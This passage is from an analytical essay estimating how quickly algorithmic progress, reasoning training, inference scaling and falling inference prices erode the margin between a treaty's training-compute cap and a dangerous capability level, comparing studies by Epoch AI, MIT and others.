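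Scher and Shah were partly asking different questions about reasoning models. Scher asked why reasoning training shouldn't count as algorithmic progress, just as the transformer does. Shah answered that training compute used to be a good measure of the resources a capability requires, but isn't when a model can use a lot of compute on each answer. He thinks the cost of that compute matters for the economically useful tasks at the edge of what models can do. Scher thinks it matters little for catastrophic risk, and cites a study in which models wrote working cyberattacks for about $24 each.

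Scher's way of counting is the right one for a cap on training compute. A model trained with less than the permitted amount is legal no matter how many tokens it uses, so a reasoning method that makes it dangerous uses up part of the margin. The compute needed to run the model would matter under a treaty that also limits how many chips anyone can use unsupervised.

The Rosetta Stone study's main estimate leaves out distilled models to isolate the effect of the final training run. Scher includes them because developers will keep using existing models to train new ones unless someone cuts off their access. His estimate of ten months is therefore too short for how long the margin lasts below a danger level that no model has yet reached.

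### Forecasts for September 2026

Scher offered to bet on his view. Shah didn't think a bet was worth the time it would take to settle, but he wrote down his own version of Scher's prediction. Both started from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, which in Scher's data took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and scored 65.9 on the index. They each forecast the least training compute with which any model would have reached a score of 65 by a year after that release.

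| Forecaster | Compute for a score of 65 (80% interval), in FLOP | Fall over the year | Years per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10^23 (1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24) | 20× (2 to 200) | 0.77 (0.43 to 3.3) |
| Shah | 3 × 10^23 (6 × 10^22 to 10^24) | 13× (4 to 63) | 0.91 (0.56 to 1.7) |

After several rounds of argument, Scher's and Shah's central forecasts of how many years of algorithmic progress a tenfold compute margin buys differ by less than two months. Shah's interval lies entirely inside Scher's. Shah cautions that he took Scher's data at face value, and he expects a score on this index to overstate what he would call catch-up progress.

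The date has passed, and nobody appears to have published a result. The obstacle is that the index has changed. Artificial Analysis replaced it with version 4.0 early in 2026, dropping three older tests, MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench, according to VentureBeat. The best models scored about 50 on the new version, compared with 73 on the old one, The Decoder reported. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) added harder tests of models working as agents and changed the weights. A smaller update in August raised scores slightly. Artificial Analysis then ranked Claude Opus 5 first with 63, so no model had reached 65 on the August version, whatever its compute.

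The index has changed again since then. In data from early November, Raschka's gallery of language models uses version 5.0, which weights knowledge work, coding, science and general ability equally. The knowledge-work part includes 220 tasks in which models produce files and a panel of judges compares the results, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. A small model that matched DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp on the old tests could still do badly on these.

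The fair way to settle the forecasts would be to score DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp on a current version of the index and find the model that matches it with the least compute. However, its starting score is uncertain. If the change to version 4.0 had lowered all scores in the same proportion as the best ones, 65.9 would have become about 45, but Design for Online's *DeepSeek* page, which copies Artificial Analysis's figures, gave the model 32.9 in April 2026. The model may have been unusually weak on the new tests, or the 65.9 may have belonged to its successor, DeepSeek-V3.2, and got into Scher's data by mistake. A small model could match a score of 33 with much less compute than a score of 45, so using the lower score as the target would make progress look faster.

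Epoch AI's Capabilities Index could be a better measure. It uses the Rosetta Stone method, which allows new benchmarks to be added while keeping old and new models on one scale. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* page gives the model a score of 144. The model ranked tenth of 142 at its release and later 100th of 242, so roughly 90 newer models have overtaken it. If one of them took about 2 × 10^23 FLOP to train, Scher's central forecast was about right. If the one trained with the least compute took more than 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP, the compute needed fell by less than half in a year, and a tenfold margin at that pace would last more than 3.3 years. Checking this requires reliable compute estimates for the smaller models among those 90, but their developers often don't publish enough information to make them.

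## Reasoning training as a gain made in one step

The rates for recent models spread progress evenly over months or years, but some of it came in one step. In late 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model. Reasoning training takes a finished language model and teaches it to work through a problem at length before it answers, using worked solutions and reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to a right answer. On some benchmarks, it improved early reasoning models about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have. A gain of that size offsets a tenfold compute margin as soon as developers adopt the technique.

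### Measuring one technique

The compute-equivalent gain, which was 7.2-fold for the transformer, can be estimated for any single technique. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, define it as C′/C, where C is the compute used to train a model before the technique is added, and C′ is the estimated compute that a model without the technique would need to match the score reached with it.

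One of their examples concerns a verifier, a model that rates candidate solutions to mathematics problems. Training the verifier on human judgements of every step, instead of on the final answer alone, raised the score by about 8 percentage points. Without that change, a model pre-trained with roughly 200 times the compute scored 72 per cent against 52, a rise of 20 points. If scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, 8 points are worth

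200^(8/20) ≈ 8,

so the compute-equivalent gain is about eightfold.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and often had only enough data for a lower bound. Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic. GPT-3 had taken 20 times the compute, so the gain was more than twentyfold. There was no significant gain on translation.

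| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting a model to reason step by step | Over 9× on several benchmarks | None | Up to 10× |
| Toolformer | Over 20× on facts and arithmetic | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Verifier choosing among 100 solutions | Over 26× on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200× |
| Step-by-step feedback for the verifier | About 8× on a mathematics test | 0.001% | Unchanged |
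| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | About 10× on a range of benchmarks | 2.5% | Unchanged |

Most of the techniques in the survey produced gains of more than fivefold, and Epoch AI's newsletter essay later gave the usual range as 5 to 30 times. At threefold a year, pre-training progress takes 1.5 to 3.1 years to produce gains that large. The techniques typically required a one-off addition of less than 1 per cent of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, 1 per cent is about what one A100 can do in a year at full speed.

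These gains are narrower than the gain from more training compute, and Davidson and colleagues suspect that combining techniques aimed at the same task gives much less than the product of their separate gains. Some of the figures are also inflated. Training InstructGPT to follow instructions was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 3,900-fold when measured by human preference ratings, which the training directly optimised, but it brought no gain on many standard language tests. A very high figure can also mean that extra compute barely helps on that benchmark.

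C′/C measures how much more compute the old methods would need to reach the better score, but the margin for a cap depends on how much less compute the new methods need to reach the old score. The two are equal only if the gain is the same at every scale, and step-by-step prompting, for example, usually helps larger models more. A gain measured on a large model may therefore overstate how far a technique lowers the danger point.

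### The tenfold estimate

In August 2025 Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applied the same measure to reasoning training. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to the pre-training compute and benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models. They used the curve to estimate how much compute a GPT model would need to match a reasoning model's score, then divided that by the compute of the model the reasoning model probably started from. On GPQA diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, this gave o1 at its highest setting a gain of about ninefold over GPT-4o.

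They repeated this on two sets of competition mathematics problems, MATH level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME, with several OpenAI models, and then compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The estimates range from no gain to a hundredfold gain, with a central value of about tenfold. Reasoning training probably added less than 20 per cent to the training compute. Adjusting for the full 20 per cent would only reduce a tenfold gain to 8.3-fold.

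The pairings are partly guesses. OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet may differ from its predecessor in more than reasoning training. The curve also leaves out other improvements in pre-training, an omission that Epoch AI thinks could make the estimate too low.

On about a tenth of the benchmarks for which Epoch AI had suitable pairs, reasoning models did no better on average. GeoBench, which asks where someone took a photograph, and a creative-writing benchmark showed barely any improvement, and OpenAI reportedly found little in personal writing and editing. The researchers tentatively suggest that this is because developers can train most effectively on tasks whose answers are easy to check. Most benchmarks consist of such tasks, so a smaller share of ordinary work probably benefits. Cyberattacks and much of AI research, which concern treaty drafters,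 are probably among the tasks that gain most, because they involve code that a computer can run and test.

### Newer reasoning models

The extra cost of using these models has since fallen. In April 2025, o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to score about 27 per cent on FrontierMath, while GPT-5.2 needed only 5 million that December, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026). Each GPT-5.2 token cost more, but the total price fell about threefold in eight months.

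It is less clear whether more reasoning training will keep bringing large gains. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* explains that OpenAI scaled up post-training because it was still a small part of total training compute and the returns were huge. In September 2025, the researchers expected that this growth could last little more than a year, because tripling post-training would soon require roughly tripling the whole compute budget. Under a cap, reasoning training on that scale would compete with pre-training for the same compute.

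The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that reinforcement learning gives poor returns on compute. From OpenAI's launch charts for o1, he calculated that matching the gain from 100 times more compute at the time of use takes about 10,000 times more compute for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI doubts the figure because the charts have few points and no numbers on the compute axis, and because better training algorithms can more than double the slope of the training curve.

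Nobody outside the AI laboratories has enough data to estimate a yearly rate of progress in post-training. Epoch AI notes that the main published figure is an informal estimate from Anthropic of threefold a year, given without reasoning. If that estimate were right, and the gain multiplied a threefold yearly gain from pre-training, total progress would be ninefold a year and a tenfold compute margin would last about 13 months.

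### What a step does to a margin

Suppose danger begins at 10^26 FLOP and the cap is 10^24, a margin of two orders of magnitude. With methods improving threefold a year, it lasts 4.2 years. If a technique worth tenfold then spreads, the danger point drops to 10^25 that day, and the remaining order of magnitude lasts 2.1 years. In general, a step worth S orders of magnitude turns a margin of M into M − S, and the formula for its life becomes

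t = (M − S) / log10(r).

The table applies this to the range that Epoch AI found for reasoning models.

| Gain from the step | Margin left, in orders of magnitude | Years left at threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 4.2 |
| 3.2× | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| 10× | 1 | 2.1 |
| 30× | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 100× | 0 | 0 |

If the tenfold step comes at any time in the first 2.1 years, the hundredfold margin runs out 2.1 years after the start. For example, steady progress cuts the margin to 33-fold after one year. A step at that point cuts it to 3.3-fold, which lasts another 1.1 years. After the first 2.1 years, less than a tenfold margin is left, so the cap fails on the day the step arrives.

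A single step of this size can erase a tenfold margin at any time. The transformer and reasoning training, each worth very roughly tenfold, came about seven years apart. Two events are too few to establish a frequency, but if such steps arrived at random, once every seven years on average, the chance of one during the 2.1 years that a tenfold margin would otherwise last would be about one in four. The margin's expected life would fall only from 2.1 years to 1.8, so the average obscures most of this risk.

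The threefold rate comes from pre-training alone, so it is right to subtract reasoning training separately. The faster rates from benchmark indexes already include reasoning training, so subtracting it would count it twice. Drafters who judge the danger point from today's reasoning models have also accounted for it, but they need spare margin for the next gain of this kind.

There may be little warning of gains from reasoning training, since DeepSeek seemed to catch up with o1 within months. Developers can also add reasoning training to a model they already have, whereas a better architecture helps only models trained afterwards. Davidson and colleagues point out that a regime based on detecting large training runs would miss such improvements, which need little compute.

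### Cost moved from training to use

Rohin Shah objected that reasoning models move computing costs from training to use, and Epoch AI's Claude comparison partly supports him. With extended thinking switched off, the tenfold gain fell to about 3.2-fold, or about half on a logarithmic scale. Even then, the newer model produced two to three times as many tokens as the old one, and extended thinking multiplied its output by a further 10 to 20.

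How much this matters depends on how many questions someone asks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes the total cost as

C_total = C_train + N × C_test

where N is the number of questions and C_test the compute spent on each. For a company that answers billions of questions, the second term can easily exceed the first. Someone who needs a few answers to a dangerous question pays almost nothing for it. As a rule of thumb, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, put the compute for one pass through a model, which produces one token, at about the square root of its training compute. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, that is 10^12 per token. A million tokens would take a millionth of the training compute, or less than an hour on one A100 at full speed, and a hundred million would take a ten-thousandth.

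In the discussion of MIRI's analysis, Shah granted that this cost wouldn't really matter if the tasks models could do at the time were catastrophically dangerous, but he thought models were far from that point. His objection is strongest where the danger comes from running many copies for a long time, as in automated AI research. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* makes the related point that if performance depends on compute at the time of use, developers can run fewer copies of each new model at once, and the first human-level systems will cost more. But for an actor who needs only one working cyberattack, the full tenfold gain counts against the margin.

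### The exchange rate

Inference compute, the compute spent running a model, can replace some training compute. Villalobos and Atkinson measured this tradeoff for several techniques, including search, repeated attempts and step-by-step reasoning, and found that the rate of exchange depends on the task.

| Kind of task | Extra inference compute | Training compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that don't need specific facts or skills | 10–100× | About 10× |
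| Tasks that need a chain of reasoning or split into easier parts | 100–1,000× | About 100× |
| Tasks where checking is cheap and many attempts are possible | 100,000–1,000,000× | 1,000–10,000× |

They had seen the last kind only in programming problems and formal mathematics.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) provides a newer measurement. To score 70 per cent on GPQA diamond, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP used 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about 10^24 used 1.6 million. He reports that 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference can replace one order of magnitude of training, but those token counts differ by a factor of 14, which is 1.2 orders. By the square-root rule, each token from the smaller models also takes about a third as much compute, so the compute used on answers rises only four- or fivefold. The comparison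 mixes models of different ages, though, and many of the training figures are estimates.

If drafters judge the danger point from models running at ordinary settings, this exchange means that anyone willing to pay for about 14 times as many tokens may already have used up a tenfold margin, without any new technique. Companies have a reason to keep ordinary settings cheap, so Villalobos and Atkinson expect more capable versions of the same models to exist at higher cost. Tests that give the model as many tokens as it can use would provide a safer estimate of the danger point.

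In every period of Ruiloba Portilla's data, scores level off as models use more tokens, although newer models score higher with the same number of tokens and can usually make use of more. He also compared two OpenAI models released together, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, the larger of which took nine times the compute to train. On SciCode, a hard test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token, but on some easier tests the smaller one gained at least as much. He concludes that his results slightly weaken Ord's worry that inference could make a 10^24 FLOP model perform like one trained with 10^27, but that compute thresholds should still allow for a possible jump in capabilities. His data don't cover repeated attempts with a check on each, the method with the largest savings in the table.

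Developers can also use inference compute before a model is finished. They let one model reason at great length, keep its best answers and train the next model on them, so compute that would have been needed on every use is needed only once. Ruiloba Portilla can't tell from public data whether laboratories repeat this in a loop, but he finds that the conditions for it exist. Estimates of training compute typically leave out the compute used to generate such data. If a cap counted compute the same way, a developer could stay below it while using far more than 10^24 FLOP to generate the data.

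## Falling prices for a fixed benchmark score

Several of the largest AI companies keep their models' training compute secret but publish what they charge for using the models, so researchers can also track progress through prices. In the best-known study, the price of reaching a given benchmark score typically fell fiftyfold a year. If the training compute for that score had fallen as fast, a tenfold margin would last only seven months. However, prices also fall for reasons unrelated to training. Adjusting for cheaper chips and shrinking profit margins leaves a fall of about threefold a year. This matches the usual estimate for pre-training but doesn't confirm it, because one figure measures the price of using a model and the other measures the compute needed to train it.

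### The cheapest model above a score

*LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (Cottier, Snodin and colleagues, Epoch AI, 2025) covers six benchmarks. For each record-setting score, it fits a line through the successive lowest prices at which a model matched that score, much as Scher did with the lowest training compute.

The table shows the price records for GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. Each price is a weighted average in which the price of input tokens, the text a user sends, counts three times as much as the price of output tokens.

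| Date | Model | Score | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 33% | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | 36% | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | 33% | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39% | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | 53% | $0.12 |

The fitted line falls 40-fold a year, though using only the first and last prices gives 27-fold. The biggest drop, twelvefold, came in the week between Mistral Large and Claude 3 Haiku. As with Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this drop reflects a difference between two companies' products rather than a week of progress.

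Cottier and colleagues found that prices fell 9- to 900-fold a year across all the benchmarks and scores, with a median of 50-fold. Taken at face value, these rates would use up a tenfold margin in 1.05 to 0.34 years, or 0.59 years at the median. Leaving out models from before January 2024 raises the median to 200-fold a year, which would use up the margin in 0.43 years.

The researchers suspect that prices have recently started falling faster, but the fastest trend is also one of the shortest. The price of matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond fell at a rate of 900-fold a year, based on four models released within seven months. The last, Microsoft's Phi 4, cost 18 times less than the one before. Without it, the rate would have been about 29-fold a year.

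*The Plunging Price of Thought*, by Emberson and Roodman, published by Epoch AI in September 2026, reports a slower fall of 13-fold a year, or tenfold in 0.9 years. It measures the cost of answering a question, which takes into account how many tokens each model needs. In an example from the study given in Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, answering 81.25 per cent of GPQA Diamond correctly cost $0.30 a question with OpenAI's o3 and $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later.

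The price of a given benchmark score falls more slowly over time. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, the cost drops 66 per cent a quarter when a model first reaches a score, and 32 per cent a quarter two years later. Those rates are about 75-fold and 4.7-fold a year, so a tenfold fall takes six months at the first rate and 18 months at the second. Emberson and Roodman suggest that a company can charge extra for a new capability until competitors catch up, but they didn't test this. If they are right, part of the steep early fall comes from shrinking profit margins.

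### What goes into a price

The price of answering one benchmark question is the product of four factors:

price = T × F × c × m

T is the number of tokens, F is the number of operations per token, c is the provider's cost per operation, and m is the ratio of price to cost. Training compute is not one of these variables. A model performs about two operations per token for each parameter it uses, so its size affects both price and training compute, while the amount of training data directly affects only training compute.

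Cheaper chips lower c. Scher and Thiergart estimate that hardware improves about 1.3-fold a year, and at that rate hardware alone would take almost nine years to cut a price tenfold. Removing the hardware improvement from a fiftyfold fall in price a year leaves a 38-fold fall, and lengthens the time for a tenfold fall only from 0.59 to 0.63 years. Software that keeps chips busier also lowers c, and so does quantisation, which stores a model's values with fewer digits so that chips can process them faster. When providers use these methods only to run finished models, the compute needed to train a dangerous model stays the same.

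Competition lowers m. In *Welcome to LLMflation*, a 2024 post for the venture-capital firm a16z, Appenzeller argues that open models reduced profit margins because rival companies can host them cheaply. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) describes providers with spare capacity selling below marginal cost to win customers. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze their prices within six weeks. Cottier and colleagues found no clear evidence that margins had shrunk, but they didn't model the causes of the fall in prices. In their data, OpenAI cut GPT-3's price from $60 to $20 per million tokens between November 2021 and September 2022 without retraining the model, and its score stayed the same.

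Prices per token don't reflect how many tokens a model uses (T), so Cottier and colleagues excluded reasoning models, which use many more tokens per answer. They also checked six of their trends against the full cost of running the benchmark. The largest difference was in a trend where the price per token fell 400-fold a year and the full cost fell 200-fold. Even at the slower rate, a tenfold fall takes only slightly longer, 0.43 years instead of 0.38.

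F falls mainly because models get smaller, but a smaller model doesn't necessarily take less compute to train. Developers can train it on far more data than they would under Hoffmann's rule, which raises the cost of training but lowers the cost of every answer. Appenzeller considers this a major reason for falling prices. For example, Llama 3.1 8B beat GPT-3's MMLU score in July 2024 at $0.10 per million tokens, 600 times less than GPT-3's original price. Meta trained its 8 billion parameters on about 15 trillion tokens, which took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, more than twice as much as GPT-3. Llama also scored much higher, so the pair doesn't measure progress at a fixed score, but it does show that a model can set a price record after a larger training run.

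Distillation also improves small models, which accounts for part of the fall in prices, but that part wouldn't make the margin run out sooner as long as nobody has a dangerous model to distil.

### Adjusting for hardware and profit margins

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to isolate the fall in T × F, the number of operations per answer. The MIT group, which also ran the retraining experiments, combined token counts from Epoch AI's benchmark runs with archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025, always using the cheapest provider. For each benchmark they fitted

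log(cost) = β0 + β1 × logit(score) + β2 × t

where t is time and logit(score) is the logarithm of score / (1 − score), which stretches differences near 0 and 100 per cent. The coefficient β2 gives the yearly change in cost at a fixed score.

They mainly used models on the price frontier, where no earlier model had both a better score and a lower cost. Among these models, the cost of a given score fell about five- to tenfold a year. To reduce the effect of profit margins, the group repeated the fit with open-weight models, which anyone can download and host, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. After the group also adjusted for cheaper chips, the remaining fall was about threefold a year.

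The table gives the results with 90 per cent intervals. All rows except the last use only models on the price frontier.

| Benchmark and models | Yearly fall in cost | After hardware adjustment | Years per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, all | 5.3× | 3.72× (1.71 to 8.07) | 1.8 (1.1 to 4.3) |
| GPQA Diamond, open | 4.6× | 3.22× (1.54 to 6.75) | 2.0 (1.2 to 5.3) |
| OTIS Mock AIME, all | 11.7× | 8.17× (3.68 to 18.1) | 1.1 (0.8 to 1.8) |
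| OTIS Mock AIME, open | 4.7× | 3.28× (1.36 to 7.89) | 1.9 (1.1 to 7.5) |
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, all | 4.7× | 3.27× (0.48 to 22.5) | 1.9 (0.7 to no fall) |
| GPQA Diamond, open, including models off the frontier | 1.2× | 0.85× (0.43 to 1.70) | No fall (4.3 to no fall) |

The hardware adjustment multiplies every rate by 0.7, apparently treating a 30 per cent improvement in performance per dollar as a 30 per cent fall in cost. Dividing by 1.3 instead would raise the open-model rate on GPQA Diamond from 3.22 to 3.5 and shorten the estimate from 2.0 years to 1.8, a small change compared with the width of the interval.

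The adjustment for profit margins is less certain. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the gap between open and closed models to competition. On the mathematics problems, the rate for all models is 2.5 times the rate for open ones, but on the science questions it is only 1.2 times. Companies charge the same per token for both subjects, so competition is unlikely to explain the difference between them. Closed models may have improved faster at mathematics, or the gap may be noise. Hosts of open models may also have been selling below cost by the end of the period, and if so, even the open-model rate overstates technical progress.

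The choice of models has the largest effect. Among all open models, including those off the frontier, the cost of a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year. After the hardware adjustment, the operations per answer appear to have risen. The group attributes this to many developers optimising for speed or other abilities, which is plausible. There is a reason to focus on the most efficient models, since a cap will fail against them first. But choosing models that were cheap for their score also favours those that scored well by chance or were priced unusually low.

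The rate of decline also depends on the score. Before any adjustment, the cost fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7-fold a year in the lowest. At these rates, a tenfold fall takes 0.7 and 4.3 years respectively, so a single figure for "the price of AI" leaves out most of the variation.

### Prices across the whole market

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a much slower fall in prices from January 2025 to July 2026. Zhu combined 4,605 benchmark scores into one capability scale, then fitted price per token as a function of capability and month. The month terms show how the price of a given capability changed across the whole market, not only for the cheapest models.

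Zhu's main estimate is that prices fell about 1.7-fold a year, so a tenfold fall would take 4.5 years (2.6 to 21). Central estimates range from 2.6 to 6.8 years under other ways of handling errors in the capability scale and when leaving out six benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data.

Averaging over the whole market explains only part of the difference from Epoch AI's rates. Zhu also tracked the price of the cheapest model above two fixed capability levels: the median for models in January 2025 and the cutoff for the top quarter. A tenfold price fall would take 5.0 years at the median level and 2.7 years at the top-quarter level. Models had already reached both levels before January 2025, and Emberson and Roodman's results suggest that prices fall more slowly for older scores.

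The result also depends heavily on the period covered. On the central estimate, the whole fall happened in 2025, and February and September account for half of the total change. The prices of existing models barely moved, while new and more capable models arrived at similar prices. Starting the series a month later lengthens the time for a tenfold fall from 4.5 to 5.4 years, and adding August 2026 shortens it to 3.2 years. The first version of the paper included August, but Zhu dropped it because its prices came from a different kind of source.

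The price per completed task would be more informative, because it accounts for the number of tokens used. Zhu multiplied each model's price by the output tokens it used on a fixed set of tests, and estimated the trend in three ways. In the table, a value below 1 means prices fell, and the brackets give 95 per cent intervals.

| Estimation window | Months covered | Price after a year, as a multiple of the starting price |
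|---|---|---|
| 7 months | September 2025 – July 2026 | 2.2 (0.85 to 5.8) |
| 13 months | March – July 2026 | 0.62 (0.23 to 1.9) |
| Whole sample at once | April 2025 – July 2026 | 1.4 (0.54 to 4.3) |

A longer window needs more data before it produces a first result, so the three series start in different months and differ even in direction. Every interval is consistent with no change. The token counts come from a single measurement in July or August 2026, which Zhu had to apply to all the earlier months. The revised paper withdraws the first version's per-task result. The new estimates don't contradict Epoch AI's 13-fold fall, because they cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in that study.

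### Why the threefold match is weak confirmation

Epoch AI's pre-training study and the MIT price study both arrive at about threefold a year, or roughly two years per tenfold. The pre-training study estimates the operations needed to train a model, while the price study estimates the operations needed to answer a question. Converting one into the other requires knowing why an answer takes fewer operations. Suppose the number falls 3.22-fold in a year, as the open-model result on GPQA Diamond implies:

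| Reason for the fall | Yearly fall in training compute | Years per tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Model and training data shrink in proportion | 10.4× | 1.0 |
| Model shrinks, training data stay the same | 3.22× | 2.0 |
| Model shrinks, training data grow to match | None | Never |
| Model stays the same, answers get shorter | None | Never |

The first row follows from Hoffmann's rule. A model 3.22 times smaller, trained on 3.22 times less data, takes about 10.4 times less training compute (3.22^2). A mixture-of-experts model trained on the same amount of data belongs in the second row, because it uses fewer parameters per token in training and afterwards. Training small models for longer moves the result towards the third row, and distillation can do the same. The real fall is some mixture of these, and we can't work out the proportions from prices.

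If the first row were the whole explanation, the price study's interval of 1.54 to 6.75 times a year would become 2.4 to 46 times a year for training compute. That range includes both the threefold pre-training rate and the 16-fold median from the Intelligence Index, so the price evidence is consistent with either. Even if the operations needed to run a model and to train it fell at the same rate, a tenfold margin would still correspond to anywhere from 1.2 to 5.3 years of progress. The two studies also cover different periods, with data up to 2023 in one and from 2024 in the other. Their results would support each other only if progress hadn't sped up in between, which is disputed.

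Gundlach and colleagues also compare their threefold annual rate with a study that found a 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency between 2023 and 2025, after accounting for hardware. That is about 1.8-fold a year, or tenfold every 4.1 years, so it supports a slower rate than theirs.

Prices measure only catch-up progress, because the price of a score can't fall until some model has reached it. The cost of running the best available model on a benchmark, by contrast, rose 3- to 18-fold a year over the period of the price study. If the danger point lies above every existing model, falling prices for older abilities are only indirect evidence about how long the margin will last.

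A price-based rate is appropriate for some questions. In Tadepalli's model, for example, compute means the compute used to run automated researchers, so it is reasonable to include a price-based estimate in the pooled rate. But using that pooled rate to set a cap on training compute would give half the weight to a quantity the cap doesn't limit.

Prices also help in judging who could afford to run a dangerous model. A sudden fall in the price of reaching a high score would be a good reason for inspectors to ask how the developer trained the model. To calculate the training compute, they would need the number of parameters the model uses per token and the amount of training data, but not the price.

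## Why the estimates differ

The table lists the main estimates of how fast the compute, time or money needed for a fixed result has fallen. The time-horizon row comes from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), which uses METR's tests of AI agents. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The row on recipes and data comes from *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website in September 2026.

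| Case | Period | Held fixed | Counted | Rate per year | Years per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, record-setters | 2012–2019 | AlexNet's accuracy | Training operations, same pictures | 1.7× | 4.4 |
| Image classifiers, fitted curve | 2012–2022 | ImageNet accuracy | All published improvements | 2.5× | 2.5 (1.1–6.9) |
| Language-model pre-training | 2012–2023 | Prediction of test texts | Pre-training, no distilled models | 2.8× | 2.2 (0.6–6.1) |
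| Retrained designs, 10^15 FLOP | 2012–2023 | Loss on web text | Model design and optimiser | 1.3× | 10.0 |
| The same, extended to 10^22 FLOP | 2012–2023 | Loss on web text | Also the split between model size and data | 2.1–2.2× | 2.9–3.1 |
| Recipes and data, 10^19 FLOP | 2019–2025 | Score on ten easy benchmarks | Pre-training recipe and web text | 1.6× | 5.1 (4.6–5.8) |
| GPT-2's level | Since 2019 | GPT-2's performance | Training operations | 1.6–1.7× | 4.3–4.9 |
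| NanoGPT speedrun | 2024–2026 | Loss of a small GPT-2 | Training time, same data | 6.5× | 1.2 |
| Capability scale | To 2025 | Capability on 38 benchmarks | All training, no distilled models | 6× | 1.3 (0.6–3.3) |
| Intelligence Index | 2023–2025 | Index score | All training, distilled models included | 16× | 0.83 (0.43–3.3) |
| Time horizon | To 2025 | Length of task | All training | 3.5× | 1.8 (0.6–3.4) |
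| Reasoning training | 2024–2025 | Benchmark scores | One technique | 10×, once | No yearly rate |
| Lowest price for a score | To 2025 | Benchmark scores | Everything that affects the price | 50× | 0.59 (0.34–1.05) |
| Price adjusted for chips, open models | 2024–2025 | GPQA Diamond score | Operations per answer | 3.2× | 2.0 (1.2–5.3) |
| Price across the whole market | 2025–2026 | Capability | Price per token | 1.7× | 4.5 (2.6–21) |

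Most of the brackets are intervals of 80 to 95 per cent, but some are ranges across benchmarks or model families, and the one for recipes and data covers one standard deviation. The bracket for the Intelligence Index goes with Scher's best guess of 20 times a year. Excluding prices, which measure the cost of use, the estimated time for a tenfold gain ranges from ten months to ten years.

### Which models and which stages of training

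Estimates based on leaders and followers differ fairly little, as long as researchers include only efficient models. From the same data, Ho and colleagues get 1.3 years when they follow the most capable models of the day, and a median of 1.0 year when they look for later models that match an older one with less compute. Including ordinary models can change the estimate much more. In the MIT price study, it made the threefold yearly fall among open models disappear.

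Estimates of pre-training leave out progress in the later stages of training. Including it would cut 2.1 years to 13 months, according to Anthropic's informal figure. But counting every stage doesn't always produce a fast rate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists two estimates for the whole of training, 3.5-fold and 10-fold a year, which convert to 1.8 years and 1.0 year.

The slower of the two is the time-horizon estimate. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker assume that a model's horizon grows with its effective compute:

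growth of horizon = e × (growth of compute + g)

Here g is the rate of algorithmic progress, and e is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when compute rises by 1 per cent and methods stay the same. All growth rates are logarithmic. Together, e and the observed growth of horizons and compute determine g. The researchers could estimate e from only two model families, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, and they advise caution about applying the result more widely.

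The estimate is sensitive to e. Tadepalli combines this estimate with compute growth of 4.5-fold a year. At that growth rate, lowering e by a fifth would raise the rate of progress from 3.5 to about 7 times a year, and a tenfold gain would take 1.2 years instead of 1.8. However, Ho and colleagues found that extra compute helped Llama 3.1 unusually little. If that is also true of its time horizon, e is too low and progress is slower than 3.5 times a year.

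### How much of the progress is better data

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If methods became ten times as efficient each year, they would have improved about a millionfold in that time. In Epoch AI's newsletter essay, Anson Ho finds it hard to believe that algorithms alone produced this gain, because the two models' designs don't look that different. He thinks better data accounts for most of it, and credits Beren Millidge with the best argument for this.

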